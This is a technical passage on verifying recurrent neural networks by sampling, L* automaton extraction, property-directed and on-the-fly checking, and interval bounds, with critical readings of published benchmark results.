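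### State properties and temporal properties

In all these examples a failure is a wrong final answer. A property can also concern the steps before the answer, and sampling may then have to cover more possibilities. Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, modelled two recurrent networks as labelled transition systems, which are graphs of states joined by labelled steps. They defined two kinds of safety property for these graphs: state properties, which are conditions on individual states, and temporal properties, which are conditions on how states follow one another in a run and are written in linear temporal logic (LTL).

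The networks were "nextchar" models, which predict the next character of a text. Vengertsev and Sherman first explored the models exhaustively to get the true rate at which each property held. They then measured how much of each model they had to sample at random to estimate that rate accurately. A small fraction was usually enough for state properties, but temporal properties required up to 20 per cent of the computations. The networks also satisfied the state properties more often than the temporal ones, and in their slides Vengertsev and Sherman judge the rates for both networks too low to count as safe.

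The gap between the two kinds of property is plausible, because a fault in the order of events can depend on several steps at once. But the 20 per cent figure doesn't carry over to larger systems. Exhaustive exploration is possible only when the set of computations is small, and even a modest sample is a large share of a small set. There are 131,071 words of up to 16 letters over a two-letter alphabet, and 15,202 draws are almost 12 per cent of them. For words of up to 59 letters, the same sample is about one part in 76 trillion, yet it supports an equally strong bound on the failure rate. The study is better evidence that sampling a modest part of the behaviour is enough to reveal failures when they are common, as they were in these two networks.

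## Learn an automaton from the network and check it

One way to verify a recurrent network is to learn an automaton that behaves like it and check this surrogate instead. Sampling tests the network one word at a time, so it can never cover all long words. Because an automaton has finitely many states, an algorithm can check it against a property for words of every length at once. Whether the result holds for the network depends on how closely the automaton matches it.

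### The L* algorithm

The classic algorithm for learning an automaton is L*, which Angluin published in 1987. It assumes a teacher who can answer membership queries, about whether a particular word is in a language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that language. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. When L* is applied to a network, such a word shows that the automaton doesn't match the network, which may still be behaving as intended.

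Running a recurrent network on a word answers a membership query about the network's language. L* records the answers in a table, which *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) describes in detail. Words label the rows and columns, and the cell in row u and column v records whether the network accepts uv, the word u followed by v. The upper rows represent the states found so far, and the labels of the lower rows extend each upper row's word by one letter. L* treats two words with identical rows as leading to the same state until a further query distinguishes them.

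Before it proposes an automaton, L* makes sure that the table is closed and consistent:

- The table is closed if every lower row is identical to some upper row, so that each letter leads from a known state to a known state. If a lower row has no match, L* moves it to the upper part and adds its one-letter extensions below.
- The table is consistent if two upper words with identical rows still have identical rows after the same letter is added to both. If they don't, L* adds a column that separates them.

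L* then builds the automaton from the table. The automaton's states are the distinct upper rows, and it starts in the row of the empty word. A state accepts if the network accepts the word that labels its row. The letter x leads from row u to row ux. If the teacher returns a word on which the automaton and the network disagree, L* adds part of it as a new column, fills in the table and repeats the process.

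If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the smallest automaton for it. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest disagreement.

### A run on the parity network

On the invented parity network, L* begins with the empty word as the only upper row, a and b as the lower rows, and the empty word as the only column. The network accepts the empty word and b but rejects a. No upper row matches the row for a, so L* moves a to the upper part and asks about aa and ab. The table is then complete:

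| Word | Part of the table | Network's answer | Matching upper row |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | upper | accepts | – |
| a | upper | rejects | – |
| b | lower | accepts | empty word |
| aa | lower | accepts | empty word |
| ab | lower | rejects | a |

Every lower row matches an upper row, and no two upper rows are identical, so the table is closed and consistent. After five membership queries, L* has found the correct two-state automaton for parity, but this automaton differs from the network on strings of 60 or more letters.

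A perfect teacher would now return a disagreement such as one a followed by 59 b's, and L* would continue. The network's language is regular, but the smallest automaton for it has 119 states because it has to track the number of letters read as well as the parity. L* gets beyond two states only if the equivalence test finds a disagreement.

### What replaces the equivalence test

No algorithm can provide an exact test for all recurrent networks, because such an algorithm could also decide whether a network accepts any word, which Bollig proves undecidable. Practical methods therefore use an approximate test.

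The simplest test compares the automaton and the network on randomly drawn words, with a larger sample at each test, as in LEXR. With ε = δ = 0.0005 and an average word length of 4, the first test of the parity automaton draws 16,589 words. There is only about a 1.3 per cent chance that any of them reveals the fault, so L* nearly always stops at two states. Passing the test guarantees only, with confidence 1 − δ, that the automaton and the network disagree on a word drawn the same way with probability below ε.

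*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the hidden states to search for disagreements instead. It starts from Omlin and Giles's 1996 construction, which divides the space of hidden states into finitely many regions and treats each region as one state of an automaton. To find where a letter leads from a region, the construction applies the network's update for that letter to the first hidden state reached in that region. This produces a second automaton, called the abstraction, to compare with the one from L*.

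The test explores both automata in parallel and pairs each region with the L* state that the same word reaches. At every hidden state it visits, it also compares the network's classification with the L* automaton's. If they differ, the test gives L* the word that led to that hidden state.

A conflict can also arise when two words w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different L* states. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its data, so no two of its states are equivalent, and some ending s must make it accept one of w₁s and w₂s and reject the other. The abstraction gives w₁s and w₂s the same answer, so at least one of the two automata is wrong. The test runs the network on w₁s and w₂s to check the L* automaton. If the L* automaton is wrong on either word, L* receives that word as a disagreement. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the test splits it with a support-vector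 machine, a standard classifier, and starts again. The first exploration uses a single region, and the test accepts the L* automaton once an exploration finishes without conflict.

Every disagreement the exploration returns is genuine, because it has been checked on the network, but Weiss and colleagues point out that acceptance does not guarantee that the network and the automaton are equivalent. For example, suppose the parity network's hidden states are partitioned into two regions, one with u + v = 0 and one with u + v = 1. The exploration then runs the network on the empty word, a, b, aa and ab, finds no conflict and accepts. L* has already queried these same five words. To reach a word of 60 letters, the exploration would need at least 60 regions, since it stops wherever it re-enters a region it has already explored.

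### Experiments with the partition test

The method works well on networks that have learned a small regular language. The usual benchmark is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over the letters 0 and 1. One of them contains the words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network on each grammar, and their method recovered each one correctly in under two seconds.

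*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* extended the experiments to 180 networks, trained on 30 random automata of five or ten states. Each extraction had a time limit of 30 seconds. In every group of networks with perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on all the evaluation words, which included random words of 1,000 letters. The least accurate group, small LSTM networks with 91 per cent test accuracy, yielded automata with an average of 68 states, although the target had ten. A surprisingly large automaton is informative in itself, because L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require one.

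These results depend on two precautions against stopping too early. The first split of the hidden-state space is deliberately fine, and the test also runs 100 random words of up to ten letters before accepting an automaton. When Weiss and colleagues removed both precautions, extraction usually finished in under a second with an automaton of about two states, and agreement with the networks fell to between 54 and 75 per cent. The partition test had accepted these automata without finding a conflict. Even with the precautions, the random words would not reveal the parity network's fault, because they are 50 letters too short.

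Random sampling alone was also enough for all seven Tomita grammars, taking about ten seconds each. The partition test had a clear advantage on balanced parentheses, where the alphabet is the two parentheses and 26 neutral letters. As with XML tags, random words rarely nest correctly. For example, the chance that a random four-letter word is (()) is 1 in 614,656. In 400 seconds, L* with random sampling reached a nesting depth of 2 for a GRU network and 3 for an LSTM. With the partition test, it reached depth 8 for both, and the resulting automata agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training words. Part of the gap arises because the sampler gave all letters equal probability.

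The GRU network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly, but it accepted a word with unbalanced parentheses, which was the second-last disagreement found in its extraction. Random sampling never found such a word.

An LSTM network that recognised simple email addresses did worse, despite 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. The partition test found three strings without an @ sign that the network wrongly accepted (25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net), each in under four seconds. The automaton was of little use. After 178 seconds it had 134 states and was almost no better than chance on the training words, and the next refinement ran out of time.

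Weiss and colleagues report that such cases are frequent among networks with perfect test scores. In the email experiment, the method found seven words on which the network and the automaton disagreed. The network had classified four of them correctly, so someone still had to compare the words with the intended language. A disagreement can come from a fault in the network or in the automaton that L* learned, and deciding which requires a property or a person to judge it.

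### A cap on the number of states

Balanced parentheses also show why L* may never stop. Each automaton it proposed was correct up to some nesting depth, and each disagreement with the network typically raised that depth by one. If a network had learned the language perfectly, the disagreements would never end, because the language isn't regular.

Mayr and Yovine's bounded L* limits the number of states and the length of the words it draws. It builds the table as before and tests each automaton by random sampling. If a test fails and the automaton is below the cap, the algorithm uses the disagreement to continue learning. If a test fails and the automaton has reached the cap, the algorithm returns the automaton with the disagreement and a note that the test failed.

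An automaton that passes the test carries the usual guarantee for ε and δ. For one that fails, Mayr and colleagues prove a weaker bound that depends on k, the number of disagreements in the final sample. They replace ε with

ε̃(k) = maxᵢ [μᵢ·ε + ln C(μᵢ, k)] / (μᵢ − k)

where μᵢ is the sample size in round i and C(μᵢ, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of μᵢ. With k = 0 this is simply ε. With ε = δ = 0.01, five disagreements raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 6.

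The bound can get worse when the user asks for more precision. Mayr and colleagues extracted automata from a network trained on nested round and square brackets. As they lowered ε from 0.005 to 0.0005 and then 0.00005, the average bound rose from 0.0056 to 0.044 and then 0.16. A smaller ε requires a larger sample, which is more likely to contain a disagreement, so more runs probably ended with a failed test.

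More computing time may not help much either. Weiss and colleagues applied their method to LSTM networks that had learned their languages poorly. When they raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata grew from 116 to 810 states on average, but their average agreement with the networks on the training words rose only from 85 to 90 per cent.

### Check the surrogate automaton

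Checking a surrogate automaton H against the property automaton A is routine. The algorithm, a simple form of model checking, runs both automata in parallel from their start states and records every pair of states that some word can reach. If it reaches a pair in which H accepts and A rejects, the letters read so far form a violating word. If it finds no such pair, L(H) ⊆ L(A) for words of every length. The number of pairs is at most the number of states in H times the number in A. For the exact 119-state automaton of the parity network, that limit is 238 pairs, and the search would quickly find a violating word of 60 letters.

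Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe this two-step approach, extract-then-check, and identify two faults in it. The first is that a pass is only as reliable as the approximation. The parity network passes if H is the two-state automaton, because H and A are then identical. For the email network, Weiss and colleagues also tried extracting an automaton by k-means clustering, which groups recorded hidden states and treats each group as one state. They got an automaton that rejects every word. It therefore satisfies any property that only forbids accepting certain words, including "never accept an address without an @ sign", which the network violates.

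If H has passed a sampled equivalence test, the words on which it and the network disagree have a total probability of at most ε. These include every forbidden word that the network accepts, because H accepts none. The model checker's result for H therefore applies to the network with the same ε and δ, or with ε̃(k) if H reached the cap and failed its test. This is the same kind of claim that plain sampling gives, even though the model checker has examined H at every length. Clustering and the partition test provide no ε unless someone also draws an independent sample.

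If the surrogate were certain to accept every word the network accepts, passing the check would prove that the network has the property. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that checking inclusion requires only such an over-approximation. L* doesn't provide one. For instance, the two-state parity automaton rejects half of the 60-letter words, but the network accepts all of them.

The second fault is that a reported violation may be spurious. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on sequences of actions from a car's cruise controller, and it classified 99.91 per cent of 16,000 test sequences correctly. The property was that a brake action may occur only after an accelerator action, with no other brake action in between. Five of the automata they extracted violated this property, but the network rejected every violating sequence that the model checker returned. They then drew two million random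 sequences for each of the five and found no violating sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted.

The surrogates were probably much less accurate than the network. For the two settings that produced these automata, the average bounds on disagreement were 7 and 23 per cent, so the model checker could find many errors that the network did not make.

Running the network on a reported word shows whether that word is a real counterexample. If the network rejects it, the property remains undecided, because H may accept other forbidden words that the network also accepts. The forbidden words that H accepts and the network rejects are all disagreements, so their total probability is also at most ε. If the total probability of all forbidden words in L(H) is greater than ε, then with confidence 1 − δ some of them are real counterexamples. This total can be computed from the two automata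 and the sampling distribution.

### Extraction research in 2025

L* needs a finite alphabet because its table has a lower row for each combination of upper word and letter. A flood-forecasting network has no such alphabet, because its inputs are vectors of measurements. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) addresses this with lattice automata, which can recognise languages over infinite alphabets. Its algorithm builds on clustering and is passive, so it learns from recorded data instead of choosing its own queries. The paper first compares the algorithm with an existing extraction method on the Tomita grammars. This comparison measures agreement on known languages, so a bound for a particular network would still require a fresh sample from a declared distribution.

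*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), a study of networks that learn parity, uses a simpler construction that can in principle give an exact result. Each hidden state that the network reaches becomes a state of the automaton. If two words lead to exactly the same hidden state, they still do after the same letters are added to both, so merging them introduces no error. If the network reaches only finitely many hidden states, the automaton matches it on words of every length.

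This would work on the invented network if its builders removed the counter n. The remaining pair (u, v) takes only the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Following both letters from each value takes six steps and proves that the network computes parity correctly for words of any length. With the counter in place, no vector recurs and the construction never finishes. Trained networks are usually closer to the version with the counter. Weiss and colleagues consider the chance of two words reaching the same hidden state too low to be worth handling in their algorithm. An extractor can merge vectors that are close but not identical, but small differences may grow over later steps, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

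## Let the property guide the search for violations

Much of the work in extract-then-check goes into modelling behaviour that is irrelevant to the property. L\* may add hundreds of states to match how a network treats some odd group of words before anyone checks whether the network accepts a forbidden one. Two methods use the property from the start. In property-directed verification, Khmelnitsky and colleagues check every intermediate automaton that L\* proposes against the property. In on-the-fly checking, Mayr and colleagues learn an automaton only for the words on which the network violates the property, without modelling the network itself.

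### Black-box checking

Both methods build on an idea from testing ordinary hardware and software. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) considers a user who has to run acceptance tests on a system without seeing its design. The user can send inputs, observe whether the system can take each one, and reset it. The system is deterministic, and the user knows its alphabet and an upper bound n on its number of states. The task is to determine whether the system can ever violate a given property.

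In the worst case, the number of steps needed to rule out a violation by testing grows exponentially with n. The proof uses automata that work like combination locks. A lock with n states has a combination of n − 1 letters. It advances by one state for each correct letter and returns to the start after a wrong one. If a tester declares the system free of violations after fewer than pⁿ⁻¹ steps, where p is the number of letters in the alphabet, at least one combination has not yet occurred in the inputs, and the system could be the lock that opens only for that one. With two letters and 41 states, ruling this out takes about a trillion steps. A tester who guessed the combination could confirm it in about 40, so good guesses can save many steps, and a partly learned automaton can supply them.

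Black-box checking therefore applies a model checker to every automaton the learner proposes. If the model checker finds a word that violates the property, the tester tries it on the real system. If the system also violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the word shows a difference between the system and the automaton, which the learner uses to improve the automaton. The tester compares the automaton with the system more widely only when the automaton satisfies the property. *Adaptive Model Checking* uses the VC algorithm for this comparison.

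Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* that most people who combined learning with model checking in practice checked only the final model. They compared this with checking the intermediate automata during learning, using 77 models of real protocol implementations and embedded controllers, including Bluetooth devices and SSH servers. Where L\*-style learning could recover the full model, checking the intermediate automata found the violations with 3.4 per cent of the queries needed when checking only the final one. On a hard set of industrial benchmarks, the method found 94 per cent of the violations. All these systems have finitely many states, so an exact automaton exists for the learner to find. A recurrent network usually has no such automaton, so the figures may not apply to it.

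### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues apply the same loop to a network R and a property automaton A. Since they have no useful bound on the number of states of R, they use random sampling for the wider comparison:

1. L\* runs the network on words until its table is closed and consistent, then proposes an automaton H.
2. A model checker looks for a word that H accepts and A rejects.
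3. If it finds one, the program runs the network on that word. If the network accepts it, the program reports a counterexample and stops. If not, the word is spurious, and L\* uses it to refine H.
4. If the model checker finds nothing, the program draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L\* uses any such word to refine H. If none turns up, the program reports that the property is satisfied.

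The guarantee for a counterexample is immediate: the model checker has established that A rejects the word, and the run in step 3 has established that the network accepts it. For a pass, the model checker has shown that L(H) ⊆ L(A), for words of every length. So a word that the network accepts and A rejects cannot be in L(H), which means that

L(R) \ L(A) ⊆ L(R) \ L(H)

where X \ Y contains the words that are in X but not in Y. The random test bounds the probability of the right-hand set below ε, with confidence 1 − δ, and the left-hand set cannot be more probable. Growing samples keep the risk over the whole run below δ, as in LEXR.

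The random test checks only for words that the network accepts and H rejects. H may accept words that the network rejects, provided that A permits them, so the test requires less than the full equivalence that extraction aims for. The proof also shows that H contributes little to a pass, because any sample that reveals no difference in step 4 would also have contained no violation of A. Plain sampling with the same words therefore supports the same ε and δ. H is useful in step 3, where it supplies words to try.

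### Two properties of the parity network

The invented parity network shows when those words help. Suppose its owners add a rule that the network must reject any word with more than 60 a's, although nothing in its design enforces this. L\* proposes the two-state parity automaton after five runs of the network. The model checker checks the automaton against the new rule and returns the shortest word with an even number of a's greater than 60, which is 62 a's in a row. The sixth run confirms that the network accepts this word. A sampler that stops before each letter with probability 0.2 would draw a violating word about once in 55 billion attempts.

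With the original property, an even number of a's, H and A are the same automaton, so the model checker finds no violation. The random test in step 4 nearly always misses the fault, as it did for extraction. The guided search is quick when the network's usual pattern leads to a violation, but it has no special advantage when the violation is a rare exception to that pattern.

The published algorithm also doesn't check whether the words drawn in step 4 violate the property. If it draws a word of 60 or more letters with an odd number of a's, that word is already a violation, but the algorithm passes it to L\* and goes on learning. Running A once on the word would end the search. Pellen and colleagues include this check in their version of the loop, as a monitor that compares every response of the system with the property and reports a violation at once.

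### Learn only the violations

Mayr and colleagues apply L\* to a different language, the set of words that the network accepts and the property forbids. For each membership query, their program runs both the network and the property on the word, and answers yes only if the network accepts it and the property rejects it. The method uses no separate model checker. The property can be any program that accepts or rejects words, so it need not be regular. It can be a grammar, a Python script (as in a study of DNA sequences), or a second network.

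The proof relies on L\* marking a state as accepting only if the query for the word that labels it was answered yes. So if the learned automaton accepts any word, some query has already found a real violation. Every yes in the table is a real violation, so a user who only wants to know whether the network violates the property can stop at the first one.

Suppose the learned automaton accepts nothing. If it passed its random test, none of the sampled words was a violation, so the violating words have a total probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If it failed the test, which can happen when L\* reaches its cap on the number of states, the word it failed on is a violation, because the automaton rejects it and the target language contains it.

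The method therefore never reports a spurious counterexample, provided that it reports only words from its queries. The finished automaton is still an approximation, so someone who picks another word from its language has to run the network on that word before relying on it.

The method cannot extrapolate from normal behaviour. For the rule about 60 a's, the first queries concern the empty word, a and b. None of these is a violation, so L\* proposes an automaton that accepts nothing, and only the random test can then find a violation. With ε = δ = 0.0005, that test has about a 1 in 3 million chance of finding a violation that property-directed verification finds in six runs. But on-the-fly checking can succeed where the network is too complicated for L\* to model. In the DNA study, every attempt to extract an automaton from the network ran out of time, while all the on-the-fly checks finished.

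### The benchmark of 138 properties

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared property-directed verification with plain sampling and extract-then-check on the 30 LSTM networks described earlier. Each network had learned a random automaton of up to 30 states over five letters. They created each property by turning some of that automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones, so networks that had learned their automata perfectly would satisfy all 138 properties. All three methods ran with the ε, δ and ten-minute limit given earlier for plain sampling.

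| Method | Checks that found a violation | Average time | Average length of the violating word | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract-then-check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification found more than three times as many violations as extract-then-check, with less than 1 per cent of the runs. Its final automata had 26 states on average, against 319 for extraction. Since the networks had learned automata of at most 30 states, most of those 319 states probably describe small errors that we don't need to model to check the property. The benchmark suits L\*, because every network's target was a regular language.

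Plain sampling, however, found 13 more violations than the guided search. So at least 13 of the 29 guided checks that found no violation missed one. Passing these networks could still have been correct, because a pass allows violations with a total probability below 0.0005.

The gap probably arose because the plain sampler had a much larger Hoeffding sample size, so it could keep sampling long after the guided search had stopped. The guided search used a formula that gives smaller sample sizes, and its first random test needs only 16,589 words.

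This also affects the times. If all 16 unsuccessful sampling checks lasted the full ten minutes, they took 9,600 of the sampler's roughly 12,700 seconds. The 122 successful checks then averaged about 25 seconds, close to the guided search's 21. The reported speed advantage of 4.5 to 1 would come mostly from checks in which the sampler found no violation, and those would have ended sooner with the smaller formula. The sampler might also have missed some of its 122 violations with that formula. We can't tell from these results which method would find more violations with equal sample sizes.

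The difference in word length is easier to interpret. A model checker can return a short violating word because it searches a small automaton, whereas a sampler reports whatever violating word it draws. A developer can read an 11-letter word and try removing letters one at a time, but most of a 111-letter word may be irrelevant to the fault.

In separate runs on an ordinary PC, with a limit of five minutes, Khmelnitsky and colleagues varied how step 4 draws its words. The numbers of violations were those given earlier, and the times followed the same order:

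| Source of the words | Checks that found a violation | Average time | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current automaton H | 109 | 38 s | 12,857 |
| Letter-by-letter sampling | 94 | 89 s | 14,647 |
| Tree search guided by the network's output | 30 | 177 s | 34,260 |

Sampling from H worked best. But the main benchmark, which apparently used letter-by-letter sampling, had also found 109 violations, on a much more powerful machine and with twice the time limit. The better hardware and longer limit therefore made as much difference as switching from the second-best sampler to the best.

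### Repeatable faults

A single violating word could be an isolated accident. To see whether it belongs to a pattern, Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran H and A in parallel on each counterexample w and looked for loops, which are words ℓ that lead from some pair of states back to the same pair. Where they found one, they split w into w₁ and w₂ at that point and built the words

w₁ℓⁿw₂ for n = 1, 2, …, 100

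Repeating the loop doesn't change the pair of states at the end, so H accepts all of these words and A rejects them all. Only the network's output is unknown, so they ran the network on all hundred words. If it accepted more than 20 of them, they recorded a "faulty flow".

In their example, the counterexample was abcee, and abce was a loop. The network accepted all hundred words made by repeating abce and adding a final e, all of which the property forbids. Of the 109 counterexamples from the guided search, 81 led to a faulty flow.

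This is more useful to a developer than 81 separate words, because a repeated block suggests what to look for in the training data. The parity network has a fault of this kind, because adding any number of b's after one a and 59 b's gives another violation. The threshold of 20 is low, though, since the procedure can try many loops for each counterexample, and a network that wrongly accepted half of all long words, without any pattern, would exceed 20 in 100 on almost any loop. Running the network on other long words that A rejects would show how much of the effect comes from the loops.

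### Robustness runs

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used the guided search to certify robustness around individual words of 50 to 500 letters, allowing one to five edits and setting ε and δ to 0.01. All the networks had 100 per cent accuracy and every method certified them as robust, so the experiment compares only how quickly the methods certify robust networks. On two simple regular languages, the guided search averaged 15.7 seconds, compared with 24.0 for sampling random edits of the word and 32.5 for sampling from an automaton for the neighbourhood. On the communication protocol and the e-commerce site, the guided search usually took 10 to 20 seconds whatever the word's length, while the sampling times grew in proportion to the length.

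The sample sizes also differ here. The Hoeffding formula requires 26,492 words at these settings, while the guided search's first test needs 530. A plain sampler that stopped after 461 words without a failure could support the same claim with less than a fiftieth of the Hoeffding sample, and would probably have been the fastest method.

A more serious difficulty concerns what ε means. The definition of robustness limits the total probability of the neighbours that the network gets wrong, and the default distribution draws words letter by letter. Under that distribution, all words of exactly 50 letters together have a probability of at most

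(50/51)⁵⁰ / 51 ≈ 0.0073

whichever stopping probability the user chooses. Substitutions don't change the length of a word, so the neighbourhood of a 50-letter word under Hamming distance has a total probability below 0.01. Every network then meets the definition, including one that gets every neighbour wrong. For longer words the limit is lower still.

The two sampling methods avoid this by drawing only from the neighbourhood, so their ε is a share of the neighbours. If the guided search drew its test words letter by letter, its ε places no real limit on errors near the chosen word. In that case only the model checker's result remains, which covers every neighbour but applies to H instead of the network.

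### Contact sequences

In a further experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained networks to recognise contact sequences, chains of people along which an infection could have spread. They used seven records of real encounters, from settings such as a hospital, a high school and a conference. Each letter in a sequence stands for a person, and the sequence is valid if each person met the next and the meetings happened in that order. For each record, they trained an LSTM network on valid sequences of length 5 to 15 and on invalid ones made by breaking valid sequences at random points. The networks averaged 99 per cent accuracy on test sequences.

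The property was that a network may accept a sequence only if each person met the next at some time. It ignores the order of the meetings, so it covers only part of the task. Even so, all three methods found violations in all seven networks. The guided search took 0.41 seconds on average and always returned a sequence of length 2, a pair of people who had never met. Plain sampling took 0.48 seconds and returned sequences of length 2 to 71. Extract-then-check also returned pairs, but it took about 11 minutes per network and built automata of 36 to 328 states.

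In the guided search, H had only two states when it led to the violation. Two states are too few to record which person came last, so H couldn't represent who met whom. H was probably little more than a guess that the network accepts almost anything of the right general form. The model checker then picked a pair that the property forbids, and running the network confirmed the guess for that pair.

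The network is wrong about each of these pairs under any reading of the task, but these mistakes are weaker evidence about the kind of sequences it was trained on. A sequence of length 2 is shorter than any valid training sequence, and a network that handles very short inputs badly might still detect the same false contact in a chain of ten people. Plain sampling found violations within the training lengths, at lengths 5 and 7, for two of the seven networks. But random lists of people also differ from the invalid training sequences, which were mostly valid chains with a few breaks. This difference can explain why a network with 99 per cent test accuracy fails within half a second of random sampling.

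Inserting the false pair into otherwise valid chains of 5 to 15 people would show which of the two explanations is right. If the network still accepts most of the chains, it has learned a contact that never happened. If it rejects them, the fault is confined to short inputs. A fault there could still matter in use, because whether two people met directly is the simplest query a contact-tracing service might handle.

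Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude from the short counterexamples that the networks had overlooked some contacts or identified wrong ones. Checking this property can support only the second claim, because a network that overlooks a real contact wrongly rejects an input, and only a check of the reverse inclusion could reveal that.

### Bracket languages

Mayr and colleagues tested on-the-fly checking on networks that had learned to match brackets. The first network handled round brackets and a neutral letter, and it classified all 50,000 validation words correctly. They checked it against the grammar of the bracket language itself. No general algorithm can decide whether a grammar generates every word that an automaton accepts, so extract-then-check has no model checker that works for all such properties. On-the-fly checking avoids this problem because it tests one word at a time.

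Random tests of up to 239,659 words found no violation and took about 1.4 seconds. Most random strings of brackets are unbalanced, so these tests give the network many chances to wrongly accept one. But they include few long strings that are only slightly unbalanced, which are likely to be harder for the network.

They also checked two properties that a correct network must violate. One was that every accepted word consists of some opening brackets followed by a larger number of closing ones, which a single matched pair violates. On average, the method found its first violation within a second. These violations confirm that the search works on easy cases and are not evidence of a fault in the network.

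The second network handled round and square brackets with 99.65 per cent accuracy, and its violations of the grammar were real errors. Mayr and colleagues ran the check five times at each of three settings and found at least one violation at every setting. With ε = δ = 0.005, the five runs averaged 24.5 seconds and the longest took 122.4. The other four must have taken about three hundredths of a second between them, enough time for each to draw one sample, find no violation and stop.

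Running the same check five times on the same network with the same settings apparently gave four passes and one counterexample. All five verdicts can be correct, because a network can pass at this setting with a failure rate of up to 1 in 200. A single run would most likely have passed.

The method can also compare two networks by learning the words on which they disagree. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the Tomita grammar of words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and another on only part of that language. Both passed a check that they accept nothing outside the grammar, with ε = 0.001. The comparison then showed that the networks differ, and closer inspection showed that the second one rejects the empty word. After retraining a network, a team could use the same comparison to find words on which the new version differs from the old one, without having to write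 a property.

### Planted faults and an empty search

For the e-commerce study, Mayr and colleagues planted faults. They trained a network on 100,000 sequences of actions on a shopping site and added sequences that break two rules but are labelled "acceptable". The rules are that nobody may buy with an empty cart and nobody may press the buy button twice in a row. They overfitted the network to make sure it learned the faults, and it scored 100 per cent on 16,000 test sequences.

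On-the-fly checking reported violations of both rules. For the empty cart, the first violation took between 0.7 and 3.9 seconds on average, depending on ε. In one example, the user opened a session, listed the products and bought immediately. The learned automaton also showed that a violation could follow whenever a user listed the products in an open session. For the double purchase, the first violation took longer, with averages of 37 to 81 seconds. Extracting an automaton for the whole network took only 8 to 36 seconds, so learning the violations alone is not always faster.

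These runs show that the method can recover faults that are known to be present, which a search on an ordinary network can't establish. They also show that a perfect test score can mean little when the training labels are wrong. The network had reproduced its training data faithfully, so only a rule from outside that data could expose the problem. But the researchers made sure the network learned these faults thoroughly, so the runs don't show how often the method would catch subtler ones.

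The cruise-controller study found no real violation of the brake rule. Model checking the extracted automata produced only spurious violations, and every on-the-fly run returned an automaton that accepts nothing. The on-the-fly runs were also much faster, averaging 0.004 to 0.5 seconds. Extraction averaged 68 seconds at the loosest setting and always reached its 200-second limit at the strictest.

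This comparison is less impressive once one looks at what the fast runs did. With no violation among its first few queries, L\* had nothing to learn, and each run amounted to one random test:

| ε (with δ = 0.01) | Sequences in the test | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 669 | 0.004 s |
| 0.001 | 6,685 | 0.075 s |
| 0.0001 | 66,847 | 0.497 s |

The pass therefore provides the same kind of evidence as plain sampling. At the loosest setting, it supports only the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 random sequences is a violation. Even that may overstate how thoroughly the test covered the brake rule, because a sequence can be a violation only if the network accepts it. If most random sequences of driving actions are illegal, as seems likely, a good network rejects most of the 669 for reasons unrelated to braking. Drawing only legal or nearly legal sequences would make the test more demanding.

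Mayr and colleagues might also have obtained a stronger result by checking one of their follow-up batches of two million sequences for any forbidden sequence that the network accepted. If they had found none, that batch alone would have supported a failure rate below 1.5 in a million with 95 per cent confidence.

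## Compute bounds on the hidden state from the weights

Every method described so far gathers evidence by running the network. To prove that no violation exists, an algorithm has to work from the weights and analyse all permitted inputs together. Most such proofs are for networks with numerical inputs, such as sound or images, and let every input vary within a small range.

### Unrolling

If a property has a horizon of T steps, unrolling can convert the recurrent network into a feed-forward network, which has no memory and passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Unrolling makes T copies of the update and connects the hidden state of each copy to the next. The unrolled network gives the same outputs as the recurrent one, so any verifier for feed-forward networks can check the property.

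The drawback of unrolling is that it adds (T − 1)·n neurons to a network with n hidden numbers, as Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer of 256 hidden numbers, unrolled over the 365 days of a flood forecast, would have 93,440 neurons. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that unrolling suits only small networks and short sequences.

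### Intervals and a first invariant

A much cheaper method keeps only the lowest and highest value that each hidden number could have. Take a network with one hidden number h, which starts at 0 and has the update

h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x)

where each input x lies between 0 and 0.1. After one step, h is between 0 and 0.1. The next upper bound is 0.5·0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15, followed by 0.175 and 0.1875. After t steps it is 0.2·(1 − 0.5ᵗ), which approaches 0.2 but never reaches it.

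This suggests the invariant 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.2. It holds at the start, where h = 0. If it holds before a step, the new value is at most 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 and can't be negative, so it also holds afterwards. This proves the bound for sequences of every length, which sampling could not do. The stricter property "h is at most 0.19" would fail at step 5, where the upper bound is 0.19375. Five inputs of 0.1 produce exactly this value, so the property is false.

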